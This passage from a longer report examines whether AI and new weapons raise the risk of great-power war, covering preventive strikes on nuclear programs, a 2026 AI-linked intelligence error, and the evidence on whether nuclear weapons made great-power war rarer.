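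Those studies did not test presidents or generals in a crisis. If the effect carries over to them, it could give both sides the confidence that Blainey thought dangerous. Accurate advice would do the opposite if it led both sides to the same estimate of their chances.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the superpowers kept smaller wars from growing into a war between them partly because they could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and could hold back the states and groups they supported. It expects AI to weaken these restraints. In its model, the chance that a small war becomes a great-power war is proportional to the chance that the powers fail to calm things down. If they fail once in 100 times, and AI raises this to twice, the risk doubles. These numbers are only an example, since the paper estimates the direction of such changes and not their size.

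Faulty advice from AI may have nearly caused a clash between great powers in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN that September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that a report had circulated in the U.S. military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

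*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives more of CNN's account. The analyst had used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write the report. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake.

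The story relies on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. U.S. Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. Three senior Democratic senators asked for an investigation, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying.

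The known facts do not show that the report "almost started a war", as one of CNN's sources said, or that the incident could have led to human extinction, as Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Boarding a cargo ship is a serious provocation, but China would still have had to decide how to respond. A similar incident happened without AI in 1993, when American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. However, the two governments had argued for weeks before that inspection, whereas in 2026, if CNN's sources are right, the Americans found their mistake only after the aircraft had taken off.

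## Preventive war against a rival's coming technology

A state may also attack when there is no crisis, because it expects a rival to be stronger in a few years. The two-period example showed how this could be rational even if a lasting settlement would have been better for both sides. A new weapon can cause fear of a rival's future strength because it can shift power much faster than economic growth does. Nuclear programs are the closest precedent for attacking a technology before it matures, and leaders have considered bombing the programs of great powers as well as small states.

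### The preventive motive

Levy's *Preventive War* traces the preventive motive to leaders' fears that their declining state will lose bargaining leverage, face growing demands, and perhaps have to fight later on worse terms. Levy considers the particular quarrel between the states secondary because "the primary issue is power". He treats prevention as one motive among several and can think of no war for which it was enough by itself.

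The political scientist Dale Copeland built a general theory of major war around this motive. In his theory, the most dangerous state is still strong but expects a deep and lasting decline. The danger is greater when there are only two leading powers. If there are several, a declining state can hope to find allies later, and a war now might weaken it to the benefit of a third power. The Cold War had only two leading powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is an important test of the theory.

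Fear of decline leads to war only under certain conditions. The expected shift in power has to be large, though Levy thinks even a limited one can be dangerous if it carries the rival over a threshold, such as acquiring its first nuclear weapon. A fast shift is more dangerous because leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise may take a fast rise as a sign of a big one, and because they have less time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. The shift also has to look permanent. According to Levy, Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s mainly because it expected Germany's advantage to be temporary.

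Preventive war also requires leaders to foresee the shift in power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a formal model in which states must estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Power shifts still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will change.

Finally, force has to be able to stop the shift without consequences that leaders would find unacceptable. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, a strike may not delay the shift long enough to justify the risk. Bismarck said that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death". Even a successful war can have consequences that leaders want to avoid. In Scott Silverstone's account, which Levy cites, Britain and France did not fight when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 partly because they feared that victory would leave Europe with an unstable and illegitimate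 order.

Politicians have a personal reason to wait, since a war now would hurt them politically, while the harm from delay could fall on their successors. But Levy notes evidence that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which could make leaders of a declining state more willing to risk war.

The preventive motive has contributed to some large wars. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the trans-Siberian railroad would soon let Russia bring far more force to East Asia. Germany had a similar fear of Russia in 1914. Copeland argues that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected trade restrictions to cut off resources Japan needed and leave it ever weaker. Railroads were part of the fear in the first two cases, but none of the attackers was trying to destroy a rival's unfinished weapon.

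### The Soviet bomb

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949. Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended, because a Soviet bomb would expose American cities to surprise attack. The historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in postwar air war planning, although attacking first went against strong American convictions and advocates of preventive war were often cryptic about it.

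American talk of preventive war became more explicit after the Korean War began in 1950. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should consider starting "a war of aggression for peace". Major General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force offered to attack the Soviet Union if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him. Time's *Background For War*, which covered both men, reported that President Truman had quieted official discussion of preventive war but that the public was still talking about it.

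The historian Marc Trachtenberg has done the most to show that Cold War leaders took preventive war seriously. He argues that they were far more drawn to it than scholars had generally recognized. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) review this argument in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*. Betts praises Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind, but finds him too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war. Another reviewer, the German historian Jost Dülffer, thinks that striking first was only ever a secondary option for Washington.

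Official US policy came closest to preventive war with a plan to take more risks. The main example in Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, is NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950. NSC-68 called for a military buildup so large that the Soviet Union would have to give ground without fighting. Paul Nitze, who drafted most of it, later described this as "taking increased risks of general war". The buildup took two years, and by then Truman's government was about to leave office. Eisenhower's government cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 it had settled for an essentially defensive strategy. Some years later, a National Security Council report stated that preventive war against Soviet or Chinese power was "not an acceptable course either to the United States or its major allies".

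Several of the conditions for preventive war were missing. American leaders did not see the shift coming in time to act. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the next month. American leaders also could not have stopped the program without great risk. In 1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. By the time the United States had many hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had some too.

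Trachtenberg also attributes the peace to each superpower's willingness, in practice, to leave the other's half of Europe alone. In his view, the serious danger came from the question of how strong and independent West Germany would become. If he is right, the heavy losses expected from a war and the lack of a dispute worth a world war both discouraged an attack, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. The case does show that a rival's coming weapon can tempt high officials of a great power to start a war, though no president did so.

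### China's bomb

President Kennedy deeply feared a Chinese nuclear bomb. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Kennedy administration's options included hitting Chinese nuclear facilities with small nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear program or let the United States do so. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

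In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China, which tested its first bomb the next month. Fuhrmann thinks the military drawbacks were part of the reason. According to an earlier State Department study, a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance with the United States only a little, and an attack would delay it by only a few years. So American leaders expected this shift but doubted that it was large enough to justify a war or that force would stop it for long.

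Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking the same program. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways of delivering one. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing's airport, and border talks began in October.

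Moscow may have spread word of a possible strike mainly to frighten China into negotiating, in which case the threat worked. If the Soviet leaders meant it, they had good reasons to hold back. Some Chinese weapons might have survived, China had an enormous army, and the Americans had made their disapproval clear. China had had the bomb since 1964, but it was fighting at the border that brought on the threat in 1969. Still, Fuhrmann uses the episode to answer Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who found preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states "hard to imagine".

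### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel has attacked nuclear programs several times, always in states much weaker than a great power. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful research, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Iraq had built a few nuclear bombs, "this country and this people would have been lost". Iran had also bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage.

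The attack was easy and carried little risk for Israel because Iraq depended on one reactor, had no border with Israel, and was busy fighting Iran. It may not have achieved much. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and in the 1991 Gulf War American bombers missed some of its nuclear facilities because American officials did not know they existed.

In 2007 Israel found a reactor in Syria and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that attacking a country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself. Syria did not retaliate, and few leaders elsewhere objected.

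Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria. Fuhrmann had listed six sites that an attacker would probably need to destroy, so the chance of success was lower. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched a little further. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have one within a year, or even months.

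An attack on Iran had also become less dangerous for Israel. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, and damaged Iran's air defenses. On June 13, 2025, it bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several military commanders and nuclear scientists. Nine days later American bombers hit Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain that Israeli bombs could not reach. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, after warning that they were coming. A ceasefire took hold on June 24.

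Israel called its June 2025 attack on Iran preemptive, but Iran was not about to attack, and doc.surf's *Preventive war* classifies the war as preventive. Russia and China, which both had close ties to Tehran, condemned that month's attacks but did not fight. International inspectors could not account for Iran's enriched uranium afterward, and by the spring of 2026 there was another war with Iran.

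### The record of attacks on nuclear programs

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In his own survey, which adds the Syrian case, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars, such as the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War and the Gulf War, that had started for other reasons. He also describes about ten pairs of states in which one considered an attack but did not carry it out. Some of these cases are less well known than the American and Soviet plans against China.

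| Who considered attacking | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1970s | A South African plant, after signs of a coming nuclear test | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
| India, 1982–87 | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation |
| Pakistan, 1984 | Indian nuclear installations | No attack |
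| United States, 1994 | North Korean nuclear plants | Officials thought the military cost too high, and a diplomatic deal ended the crisis for a time |

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the other state was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests diverged. Every state attacked while it had no nuclear weapons was undemocratic. The result for violent conflict is statistically strong, with an estimate nearly three times its standard error. Other researchers got the same number when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the finding on new cases.

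More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own cases, in which military costs helped stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation helped stop India. With so few attacks, a statistical study can easily miss a moderate effect. Leaders may also dismiss the most dangerous attacks so quickly that no record survives.

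The difference between weak and strong targets is much clearer. Germany is the only great power on Fuhrmann's list of states that suffered attacks, and its attackers were already at war with it. British commandos tried and failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear program, and Allied bombers and saboteurs later attacked it. Great powers at peace with each other have considered such attacks in at least three cases (the United States against the Soviet Union and China, and the Soviet Union against China) but have carried out none.

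Under Powell's rule, the more a war would destroy, the larger a power shift has to be to make it worth fighting. Israel could destroy Osirak in an afternoon and expect little retaliation. An American president who bombed Soviet or Chinese reactors would have had to expect a major war, and could not have counted on ending the program. The deterrent is even stronger when the rival can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States and China going to war over AI research.

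Three cases without an attack are not enough to show the risk is tiny. If each had carried a 20% chance of war, all three would still have ended peacefully about half the time. Small strikes can also start bigger wars. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, and perhaps probable, if Indira Gandhi had let the raid on Kahuta go ahead.

### Why some programs never start

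The list of attacks leaves out any programs that governments abandoned or never began because they feared an attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid power shifts come from a government's decision to invest in weapons. The threat of attack can deter a government from making that decision.

The following example simplifies their argument and uses invented numbers. State B can spend 20 on a weapon that will gain it 100 at the expense of state A. Before the weapon is ready, A can destroy the program in an attack that would make A lose 30 and B lose 100. Suppose first that A can see everything B does. If B started the program, A would attack, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. B knows this and would lose 120 in total, so it doesn't start the program and there is no war.

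If the weapon would gain B only 25, A would accept that loss rather than lose 30 by attacking. B would build the weapon, and again there would be no war. So when A can see what B is doing, small shifts happen peacefully and the threat of attack prevents large ones.

Now suppose that A cannot see whether B has a program. If A never attacked, B would build the weapon. But if A were sure that B was building it, A would attack. The only stable outcome is one in which neither can predict the other:

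- A is willing to attack only if the chance q that B has a program is high enough that 100q is at least 30, so q must be at least 30%.
- B is willing to build only if the chance s of an attack is low enough that 100(1 − s) is at least 20, so s can be at most 80%. (The damage from an attack does not affect this choice, because A would attack just as often if B built nothing.)

In equilibrium, B builds the weapon 30% of the time and A attacks 80% of the time. Since A attacks without knowing whether B is building, 70% of its attacks fall on a B that has no program. If an attack reduced A's payoff by only 10, B would build just 10% of the time, and 90% of the attacks would be mistakes. So when A can attack more easily, B builds less often but is just as likely to be attacked.

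Even imperfect inspections can restore peace. If A attacks only when it has proof that B has a program, and has at least a 40% chance of getting that proof when the program exists, B cannot gain by starting one. The risk of being caught and losing 100 outweighs the chance of success.

David Lake explains on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that in Debs and Monteiro's full model, new weapons take time to affect the balance of power, so the stronger state can attack in the meantime. Preventive war becomes more likely when it would be effective and do the attacker little harm, and when the stronger state is very unsure what the other is doing. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Bush had told the United Nations that Iraq's government was "a grave and gathering danger". After the invasion, American searchers found old and decaying chemical weapons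 but no working nuclear program.

The model fits Iraq fairly well, except that in it Washington has no way to reduce its uncertainty. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active nuclear program, but the United States invaded anyway, so more inspections might not have changed the decision.

The threat of attack also has little effect on a government that expects an attack whether or not it arms. A state can make the threat only if it would rather attack than live with the new weapon. The United States preferred to live with the Soviet and Chinese bombs, at least after it had weighed the consequences of attacking, so both programs went ahead without a war. Between great powers, then, the rival has usually gotten the weapon.

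### Whether hostility picks the targets

A specialist could accept all of this and still argue that preventive war depends on hostility between the states rather than on the technology. Nobody bombed the British or French nuclear programs. Fuhrmann notes that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb, and attributes this partly to the two countries never having fought a major war. Similarly, in the model of *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state can contain a rising one without war and watch how it responds, so preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own.

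Iran may be the best evidence for this view, because its politics changed faster than its technology. In the 1970s the Shah's government hired a West German company to build a nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Israel did not treat this as a threat, and in 1977 it asked Iran to discuss a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear facilities. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers called for Israel's destruction, and Israeli leaders came to see an Iranian bomb as a danger to Israel's existence.

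But hostility does not explain the timing of the attacks. Israel and Iraq had been enemies since 1948, and Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981 because it believed the reactor would soon start operating. It also bombed Syria's reactor before startup, after decades of hostility in which it had seen no such target there. In both cases the technology had changed while the states and their dispute had not, and without the reactors Israel would have had no reason to attack those sites when it did.

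This reasoning works less well when the attacker has other aims. Iraq bombed Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a broad campaign against Iranian industry, and would have bombed Iran even if Bushehr had not existed. Israel's 2025 attack on Iran killed commanders who had no role in enriching uranium. In such cases a nuclear program may be one of several reasons for attacking, or an excuse.

Hostility and technology can both help explain an attack, because the effect of each can depend on the other. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is zero between friends, with or without a nuclear program. Between enemies, it is 1% when neither has a program and 5% when one does. A study comparing friends with enemies would correctly conclude that hostility determines which states are attacked. Yet when one of two enemies has a program, that program would account for four-fifths of the risk.

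## Whether nuclear weapons made great-power war rarer

No major nuclear power has fought a full-scale war against another since the Soviet Union and China built their bombs. If nuclear weapons are the reason, then a weapon has changed whether great powers go to war, not only how they fight. The Henry Jackson Society's *Is War Declining* notes that many people credit nuclear weapons, but great-power war had been getting rarer for centuries before 1945.

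### Why an arsenal can deter a stronger army

For most of history a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Bombers had begun to change this by 1940, and nuclear missiles ended it. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that this change mattered more than the size of the explosions. A country losing on every front can still destroy its enemy's capital, so winning on the battlefield no longer keeps a country safe.

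In most of the bargaining examples, war did each side damage worth about a tenth of the prize. If a war would destroy state A's largest cities, the damage to A might be 50 times the value of any border province. A would then be far better off giving up the whole province than fighting for it, even if it were certain to win. The same is true of B, so both sides would prefer any division of the province to war.

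But it would also be suicidal for B to use its weapons over a province, and A may doubt that B would do it. What deters A is the chance that B might, or that the fighting might get out of control. Let p again be A's chance of winning, r the chance that a war goes nuclear, and C the loss if it does, measured in multiples of the prize. Leaving out the ordinary costs of fighting, A gains by attacking only if

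p > rC, or r < p / C.

If A has an 80% chance of winning and C is 50, A should attack only if it believes the chance of nuclear war is below 1.6%, and leaders can rarely be that certain in a war.

Fearon, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, describes this as a change from wrestling matches to auctions. The bigger, stronger or more skillful side wins a wrestling match. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, or even by accepting limited nuclear damage, and the side willing to bid higher gets its way. Suppose A values an island at 10, B values it at 30, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A will accept a risk of up to 1% and B up to 3%. If each move in the crisis adds half a percentage point, A gives up after two moves, and a larger army would not help it. In most auctions only the winner pays, but here both sides have already run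 the risk by the time one backs down. If A wrongly thinks that B will quit first, the bidding can go on longer than either wanted.

Fearon concludes that when both sides have nuclear weapons, how much each cares about the dispute becomes at least as important as the balance of conventional forces. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but Fearon sees no sign that this has helped it make Kim Jong Un give up his. Specialists who say that resolve decides these contests are therefore largely right, but nuclear weapons are the reason it does. If the same two states had the same resolve but only conventional arms, they would be back in a contest of strength, and the stronger one might well choose to fight.

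In Fearon's account, the risk of nuclear war never falls to zero, and it grows the more both sides care about the issue in dispute. His examples are Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan.

### Five centuries of great-power wars

Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reprints Levy's list of the 119 wars from 1495 to 1975 that involved a great power. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them. Sorting these by starting year gives the following distribution.

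| Wars that began in | Great-power wars | Average battle deaths among great powers, per war |
|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 33,000 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 225,000 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 349,000 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 464,000 |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 4.3 million |

The exact figures depend on debatable choices. Levy splits the Thirty Years' War into four wars and dates the Napoleonic Wars from 1803, which places them in the nineteenth century. The five wars after 1900 are the two world wars, the foreign intervention in Russia's civil war, a short Soviet-Japanese war in 1939, and Korea. Levy later counted only three, leaving out the Soviet-Japanese war as too limited and Korea because China was arguably not yet a great power.

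The Korean War is a hard case for the idea of a nuclear peace. The United States had the bomb and China did not, and they fought for almost three years. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, adds that the revised list of wars he built with colleagues also counts the Soviet Union as a participant. Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea when the Soviet nuclear arsenal was still very small, and both governments kept quiet about it.

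Great-power war began to decline long before nuclear weapons existed. The number of great-power wars fell by 37 to 50% from each century to the next until 1900. The share of time great powers spent at war began to fall later. *The Past and Future of War* puts it at 95% in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% in the eighteenth, and 29% between 1815 and 1914. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the second-longest peace among the great powers was the 43 years from 1871 to 1914. A scholar writing in 1913 could have argued from that peace that railways, trade or machine guns had made such wars obsolete.

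If the old trend had simply continued, the twentieth century would have had about three great-power wars, which is the number Levy counts. But all three began in its first half. To see how surprising the peace since then is, take the eight great-power wars on Levy's list that began between 1816 and 1945, or one about every 16 years. If such wars kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be under 1%. Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

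- If Korea counts as a great-power war, the chance of having no more than one is about 4%.
- If the older decline continued and halved the rate, the chance of having none is about 8%.
- If only wars as big as the two world wars count, the chance of having none is about 29%.

The first three figures suggest that great-power war has probably become rarer since 1945 for some reason other than luck. They may overstate the case, because wars tend to cluster and starting the count just after a great war makes a decline easier to find. The figures also don't show why such wars would have become rarer.

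Other changes at about the time nuclear weapons appeared could also explain the peace between great powers. Levy points out that the Cold War combined nuclear weapons with a world of only two leading powers, so theorists who credit the two-power system for the peace cannot easily separate its effect from that of nuclear weapons. Their explanation has weakened since 1991, because the two-power system ended and Russia and the United States still have not fought. Democracy is another possible explanation, since democracies almost never fight each other and many of the old great powers, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, became democracies. This may be enough to explain why France and Germany are at peace, but it does not explain the peace between Washington and Moscow, or between Washington and Beijing since 1953. Trade does not explain the Soviet case either, since the superpowers traded very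 little. There are therefore fewer alternatives to the nuclear explanation for peace between the most hostile pairs of great powers.

### Whether the peace could be luck

Other studies, which cover all wars between states, are less encouraging. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether chance could have produced the peace since the Second World War. He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, kept the year each one began, and gave each a new size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. He repeated this many times to create simulated histories in which the probability that a war would be large never changed.

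From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths), or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. The drop could be due to chance, since 62% of the simulated histories also contained a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful. Even a run as bad as 1914–39, with its ten large wars, appeared in 11% of them. Clauset concluded that the present pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could rule out chance by their usual standard.

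It takes so long because wars differ enormously in size. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* calculates that if Americans' heights varied in the same way, most people would be about 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A long run of smaller wars therefore doesn't show that very large ones have ended. The paper puts the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century, assuming nothing has changed since 1823.

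Supporters of the nuclear peace theory can object that Clauset looked for a quiet stretch anywhere in each simulated history, while the theory predicts one after the bomb. With 24 large wars in 181 years, a 64-year period chosen in advance should have about eight or nine. By a simple calculation, the chance of five or fewer is about 15%. That is still too high to rule out luck, but much lower than Clauset's 62%.

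A more serious problem is that the test covers every state in the world. The bomb could have stopped wars among great powers while other states fought more, leaving the total almost unchanged. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* raises this possibility, noting that wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia as Europe grew peaceful. It also allows that some change may have occurred, though not a dramatic one. Clauset's work is therefore good evidence against the idea that large wars in general have ended, but weak evidence about whether two nuclear powers are less likely to fight each other.

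In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested several versions of the claim that war is declining and rejected nearly all of them. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he found that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He found no significant change in how deadly wars were. This timing does not fit the idea that nuclear weapons reduced conflict, because conflict was still frequent through four decades of nuclear standoff and fell when the Soviet Union collapsed, with thousands of warheads still in place. But most of these conflicts had nothing to do with a nuclear power's decision to fight another one.

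Braumoeller's greatest worry was escalation. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that any war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. At 50 wars a century, at least one would more likely than not become that devastating. He put the chance of a war that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle at about 13% per century. These figures assume that wars between nuclear states escalate like other wars. They may not, since leaders who could lose their cities have an unusually good reason to stop, but if they did not stop, the war could grow much faster.

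Reiter accepts Braumoeller's main finding but is more hopeful about the future. In 2020 he noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, apart from the ambiguous fighting between Russia and Ukraine, and that this was the longest such break since before Napoleon. Less than two years later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Mueller's argument that major war was already dying

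John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, agrees that major war has become much less likely but attributes little of the change to nuclear weapons. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) he compared war to dueling and slavery, which people once thought natural and later came to find disgusting or absurd. He argues that the First World War changed attitudes toward war among developed countries in the same way, and that the Second, which he blames largely on Hitler, reinforced the change. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with what they had won by 1945. Moscow also knew how many tanks and planes American factories could build, so it had little reason to want even a conventional war.

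Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor one. He argued that the higher jump is more frightening, but nobody who enjoys life will make either. Levy's count fell steadily before 1945, which fits this view well. *Apparent decline of war*, a short article that quotes Mueller, reports that annual battle deaths worldwide have fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s. However, any count that starts near a period of huge wars will show a steep fall.

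The comparison is flawed because people do sometimes jump from the fifth floor, expecting to land safely. Europeans in 1939 remembered the trenches well. Hitler went to war anyway, and in 1940 he defeated France in six weeks with losses he found acceptable. A leader can hope for a short conventional war, and Blainey's theory suggests that such hopes are common. A leader would find it much harder to hope for a short war with few losses against a country with hundreds of hidden warheads.

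Both explanations may be right. If the memory of 1945 and the fear of nuclear war were each enough to prevent a war in 1955, removing only one of them would not have led to war. But memories fade, and hardly anyone who fought in the Second World War is still alive, let alone in office. If the memory of that war was the main thing keeping the peace, the peace should be getting weaker. The arsenals are still there, so they probably account for more of the peace now than when Mueller wrote.

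### Comparing pairs of states

Scholars can compare pairs of states instead of counting wars worldwide. They usually list every pair in every year, record whether the two had an armed dispute or a war, and test whether this depends on how many of the two had nuclear weapons. They also adjust for factors such as distance, alliances and relative strength. Three such studies each reached a different conclusion.

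Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. In the same year, Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic status but had little effect on whether it fought. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs.

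Bell and Miller point out that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. An estimate this large usually means that the data contain no wars between such states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile pairs without nuclear weapons go to war once in 200 years on average, and that scholars have observed nuclear pairs for a combined 400 years without a war. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect two wars in that time, and there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none, so the evidence for an effect is suggestive at best. But the estimate that fits the data most closely is that nuclear pairs never fight, and some statistical methods therefore produce an absurdly large effect. More cautious methods give an inconclusive result. A single war can also change the answer, so it matters whether a scholar counts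 the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan as a war.

Bell and Miller did not show that nuclear weapons have no effect. There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states, and wars are so rare, that their test could easily miss the effect even if nuclear weapons cut the risk of war by half or three-quarters.

Gartzke and Jo focused on why states build nuclear weapons. Governments with dangerous enemies want them most, so nuclear states would have more conflicts than others even if the weapons had no effect. Simply comparing nuclear and non-nuclear states would therefore understate any peaceful effect. Gartzke and Jo tried to correct for this by separately estimating which states were likely to build the weapons, so their result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

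The evidence on pairs with one nuclear state is also unsettled. Bell and Miller found that these pairs had more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because states take on wider interests once they have the bomb. *Does the bomb really embolden?* reanalyzed the same evidence and found this effect less robust. Bell and Miller had included all pairs of states and treated them as comparable, which meant comparing India and Pakistan with pairs of distant countries that have nothing to fight about.

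### Restraint at the top, violence below

If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer entering smaller conflicts. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. It would mean that nuclear weapons prevent the largest wars but permit or even encourage smaller ones. Three crises show how the two effects can occur together.

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union and far stronger conventional forces near the island. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead, and Khrushchev did not try to break it. On October 27, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot, but Kennedy decided not to retaliate. The next day, Khrushchev agreed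 to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was stronger in the area and more concerned about missiles so close to its coast, so the outcome cannot show whether strength or resolve mattered more. But the United States held back from an attack it would probably have carried out if Cuba had had no nuclear protector. The leaders also did not control all of the risk. On the day an American spy plane was shot down over Cuba, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

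India and Pakistan are not on Levy's list of great powers, but no other pair of nuclear states has fought each other as often. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year Pakistani soldiers, whom their government described as local militants, had crossed the line that divides Kashmir and taken up positions in the mountains near Kargil. India fought for more than two months to drive them out, and by most counts over 1,000 soldiers died. But India ordered its air force to stay on its own side of the line and, unlike in 1965, did not open a second front. Pakistan's prime minister agreed to a withdrawal after meeting President Clinton in Washington. Reiter credits American mediation with limiting escalation in this crisis and another in 2002.

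In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-governed Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. On May 7 India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-governed Kashmir. Over the next three days the two countries fought in the air and attacked each other with drones and missiles. India also bombed several Pakistani air bases, one near the capital. Dozens of people died. A ceasefire followed on May 10, and neither army had tried to invade.

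India and Pakistan sent whole armies across the border in 1965 and 1971, but they have not done so since their nuclear tests in 1998. That fits the theory, although they had also avoided it for most of the 27 years before the tests. The limits of what seems safe have also moved. India would not let its planes cross the Line of Control in 1999, but it bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and hit air bases there in 2025. After each crisis that ends well, both governments may conclude that they can go a little further next time.

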